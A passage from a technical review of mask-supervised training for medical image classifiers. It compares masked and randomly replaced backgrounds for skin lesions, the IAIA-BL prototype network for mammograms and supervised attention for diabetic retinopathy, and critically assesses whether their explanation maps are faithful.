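| Masked images, then whole | 83.1% | 65.7% | 0.734 |
| Ordinary network, then 50% whole images | 86.8% | 55.0% | 0.673 |
| Ordinary network, then 75% whole images | 85.3% | 71.9% | 0.780 |
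| Ordinary network, then 90% whole images | 94.0% | 51.2% | 0.663 |

Three more networks trained on the same mixtures without starting from the ordinary melanoma network, and their F1 scores ranged from 0.588 to 0.734. Five of the six networks trained on mixtures therefore did worse than ordinary training. The successful one also had 15 extra epochs of training, and Donde chose it by its validation score without describing a separate test set.

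The networks may have been validated on different images. The reported accuracy, precision and recall together imply that about 20% of the validation images were melanomas for the 75% mixture, but 17% for the mixtures on either side of it.

Donde concludes that greater focus on the lesion is associated with better diagnosis. One person judged this focus by eye on 40 images, using Grad-CAM and two methods that perturb the image, Sobol' and RISE. For the best network, the number of maps that largely missed the lesion fell from 4 to 1 with Sobol' and from 11 to 8 with RISE, but stayed at 17 with Grad-CAM. These are small changes in a subjective measure. Even if they are real, comparing three networks cannot show that better focus caused the better diagnoses.

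### Replacing the background at random

Instead of a uniform colour, a developer can give each lesion a background from a randomly chosen image. The background then no longer predicts the label, so using it becomes costly. In the toy classifier from the introduction, z = 2 × lesion + 3 × ruler, suppose that half of all the new backgrounds contain a ruler, whatever the diagnosis:

| Edited image | Loss when using the ruler | Loss when ignoring it |
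|---|---|---|
| Melanoma with ruler | 0.007 | 0.127 |
| Melanoma without ruler | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Benign mole with ruler | 1.313 | 0.127 |
| Benign mole without ruler | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Average | 0.393 | 0.127 |

The classification loss is now lower for the version that ignores the ruler, without any saliency map. Like the perturbations of Heo and colleagues, this discourages the steep response to the ruler that a gradient penalty misses. The classifier also trains on full images, so it may not need a mask at test time.

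Random replacement depends on convincing edits. A visible seam around the pasted lesion would reveal its outline, and a mask that includes part of the ruler would carry that shortcut into the new picture. Random replacement also separates the lesion from useful surroundings, such as sun-damaged skin, and would not remove a colour tint on the lesion itself. Nunnari and colleagues tested only uniform backgrounds, as did Donde, so their results do not show how well random replacement works for skin lesions.

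### Comparing a mammogram with prototypes

The other approach changes the network so that a map becomes part of its calculation. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues built such a network, IAIA-BL, for masses in mammograms. They describe it in *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021) and at greater length in *IAIA-BL* (2021).

IAIA-BL first classifies the margin of the mass as circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct or spiculated (with spikes radiating from it). VGG-16 layers turn the image into a 14 × 14 grid with a list of 512 numbers in each cell. The network compares every cell with a set of prototypes, which are lists of the same length taken from training images. If d is the squared distance between a cell and a prototype, their similarity is

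s = ln((d + 1)/(d + ε)),

where ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2, a distance of 1 scores 0.69 and a distance of 9 scores 0.11. The similarities form one map per prototype. The network averages the highest 5% of the values in each map and combines these averages into a score for each type of margin. A final formula turns the three margin scores into a probability of cancer.

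A radiologist marked the revealing parts of the margin on 30 training images. For the other images, the mask was a rectangle around the mass. Let M be 1 inside the marked region and 0 outside, and let P_j be the map for prototype j, enlarged to the size of the image. The additional loss for an image is

Σ_same ‖(1 − M) × P_j‖ + Σ_other ‖P_j‖.

The first sum covers prototypes of the correct margin type and penalises similarity outside the region. The second covers prototypes of the other types and penalises similarity anywhere. The maps come from the forward pass, so this loss needs no second derivative.

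The full collection held 1,136 images from 484 patients, but Barnett and colleagues left out two types of margin, which reduced it to 516 images. They tested margin classification on 78. ProtoPNet, the older network on which they based IAIA-BL, also uses prototypes but has no annotation loss. Localisation is the share of the map's top 5% of pixels that lies inside the lesion rectangle or the finely marked region:

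| Network | Margin AUC | In lesion rectangle | In marked margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL | 0.951 | 94% | 41% |
| ProtoPNet | 0.911 | 51% | 24% |
| VGG-16 with Grad-CAM | 0.947 | 45% | 21% |

Localisation improved greatly, and IAIA-BL classified margins about as well as an ordinary VGG-16, even though the researchers favoured the VGG-16 by choosing its checkpoint by accuracy on the test set. For predicting cancer, IAIA-BL had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.87 for a VGG-16 trained directly on that task and 0.91 for radiologists. With 75 test cases, the difference between the two networks could be due to chance.

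Barnett and colleagues say that the other networks freely use confounding information, but they infer this from the maps. They did not edit the images to see which regions affected the diagnosis, and in the longer account they leave tests with known confounders to future work.

The design restricts some shortcuts because cancer labels train only the final formula, whose only inputs are the three margin scores. A feature that predicts cancer but is unrelated to margin type therefore cannot directly affect the diagnosis, though a feature that predicts both could still affect it through the margin scores.

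### Training the attention that pools the image

In *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection*, Alghamdi, Alsolami and Saleh (2026) supervise an attention layer that feeds the prediction. Their network detects four signs of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina: microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels), haemorrhages, hard exudates and soft exudates.

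A convolutional network followed by four transformer layers turns each photograph into a 32 × 32 grid of tokens. Each sign has its own query, a learned list of numbers that the network compares with every token. The comparison gives token i a weight a_i, and the weights sum to 1. The network uses them to average the tokens, then calculates from the result whether the sign is present. The extra loss is

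0.3 × Σ_i m_i × ln(m_i/a_i),

where m_i is the mask on the same grid, rescaled to sum to 1. Any cell that touches a lesion counts, so even a microaneurysm five pixels wide stays in the mask. If the lesions occupy four cells, the sum is zero when each cell receives 25% of the attention and 0.92 when each receives 10%. It grows without limit if one of the four receives almost none. The network must therefore spread its attention over all the lesions, although a single one would be enough for a positive diagnosis.

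The team trained on 832 images from two collections, DDR and TJDR, and repeated the main comparison with four random seeds. In the table, each cell gives the result without and then with the mask loss. Localisation is the probability that a lesion pixel receives more attention than another pixel of the retina:

| Sign and test set | Detection AUC | Localisation | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
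|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhages, DDR | 0.938, 0.938 | 0.780, 0.948 | 0.707, 0.540 | 0.908, 0.890 |
| Haemorrhages, TJDR | 0.861, 0.925 | 0.815, 0.992 | 0.649, 0.532 | 0.819, 0.825 |
| Microaneurysms, DDR | 0.567, 0.584 | 0.777, 0.952 | 0.610, 0.495 | 0.833, 0.848 |
| Soft exudates, DDR | 0.799, 0.814 | 0.873, 0.990 | 0.488, 0.459 | 0.597, 0.646 |

Localisation rose for all four signs on both test sets, while detection usually changed little. Alghamdi and colleagues conclude that the classification loss handles the prediction and the mask loss handles the explanation. Removing masks from half of the training images left both results almost unchanged.

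An attention map can locate lesions precisely even when the model is poor at detecting which images contain them. The attention located microaneurysms as precisely in DDR as in TJDR, but the detection AUC was 0.906 in TJDR and barely better than chance in DDR. Nearly all the DDR images without microaneurysms contained haemorrhages, many of which looked just like microaneurysms.

The deletion scores are better evidence of faithfulness than localisation is. They improved in all eight comparisons, five of them significantly. But pixels were deleted according to each network's own map, so the network without the mask loss may have relied on the same lesions but had a map that failed to show it. Deleting the lesions themselves from both networks' input images would test whether their reliance differed, but Alghamdi and colleagues do not report this.

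They also compared the attention maps with integrated gradients on two example images. The attention maps showed compact spots on the retina, while the integrated gradients were more diffuse and spread onto the black border. The attention maps are therefore easier to read, but not necessarily more faithful. If the baseline for integrated gradients was an average colour, a black border could receive attribution. Deletion tests on both kinds of map would have made the comparison more informative.

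### Whether built-in maps are faithful by construction

Barnett and colleagues claim that their explanation is guaranteed to match the model's reasoning. This is true of the last part of the calculation. In IAIA-BL, the similarities determine the margin scores, and in the retinal network, the attention weights determine how much each token contributes to the average. A Grad-CAM map, by contrast, is not used to compute the prediction.

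But the map weights features, and those features may combine information from distant pixels. Suppose the lesion token in an attention-pooling network has a value of 5, of which 2 comes from the lesion and 3 from a ruler that earlier layers mixed in. If that token receives all the attention, the logit is 5 and the whole map lies on the lesion, even though removing the ruler would lower the logit to 2. The map correctly shows which token the network used, but not which pixels the token's information came from.

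The retinal results suggest that such mixing happens. Without the mask loss, 16% to 31% of the attention fell outside the retina, where there is nothing to diagnose, yet detection was only slightly worse than with it. Alghamdi and colleagues explain that their transformer layers let every token carry information from the whole image. A token on the black border could therefore carry evidence of a haemorrhage. Mixing could also bring evidence from elsewhere in the image into a token on a haemorrhage.

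IAIA-BL has no transformer layers, but each cell of its VGG-16 grid has a receptive field 196 pixels wide on a 224-pixel-wide image. The mixing may be weaker than in the retinal network, but the architecture still allows it.

The retinal network has eight attention heads, each with its own weights. The mask loss applies to their average, which can hide where a single head attends. If one head attended only to a ruler and the other seven only to the lesion, the average map would have 12.5% of its weight on the ruler. That head could still have a large effect on the prediction if the values it passed on were large.

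### Choosing where to use the mask

The approaches differ in when they need a mask and in how much they constrain the classifier:

| Approach | Masks | Main cost | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency penalty | Training images | Computing and differentiating the map at each step | At best, low attribution outside the mask in one type of map on the training images |
| Cropping | Training images and new patients; a box is enough | Finding the lesion in every image | Pixels outside the rectangle cannot reach the classifier directly |
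| Blacking out | Training images and new patients | Accurate segmentation of every image | Pixels outside the outline can affect the classifier only through the mask |
| Random backgrounds | Training images | Producing realistic edits | The replaced background does not predict the label in the edited images |
| Built-in map | Some of the training images | A new architecture and a full retraining | The prediction uses the map, but not only the pixels beneath its bright areas |

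For a ruler beside a mole, cropping is a sensible first attempt because it needs only a bounding box and improved accuracy on the largest skin dataset. It fails if the ruler lies inside the box. Random backgrounds could handle that case if the mask separates the ruler from the lesion. Blacking out the background gives the strictest control over which pixels the network sees, but it lowered specificity the most in the skin studies.

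A built-in map makes more sense when clinicians will inspect the explanation for each patient. It can also work with few detailed annotations, as the 30 marked mammograms suggest. A team that mainly wants to remove a shortcut has less reason to rebuild its network, since neither the mammography study nor the retinal study tested whether the new design did that.
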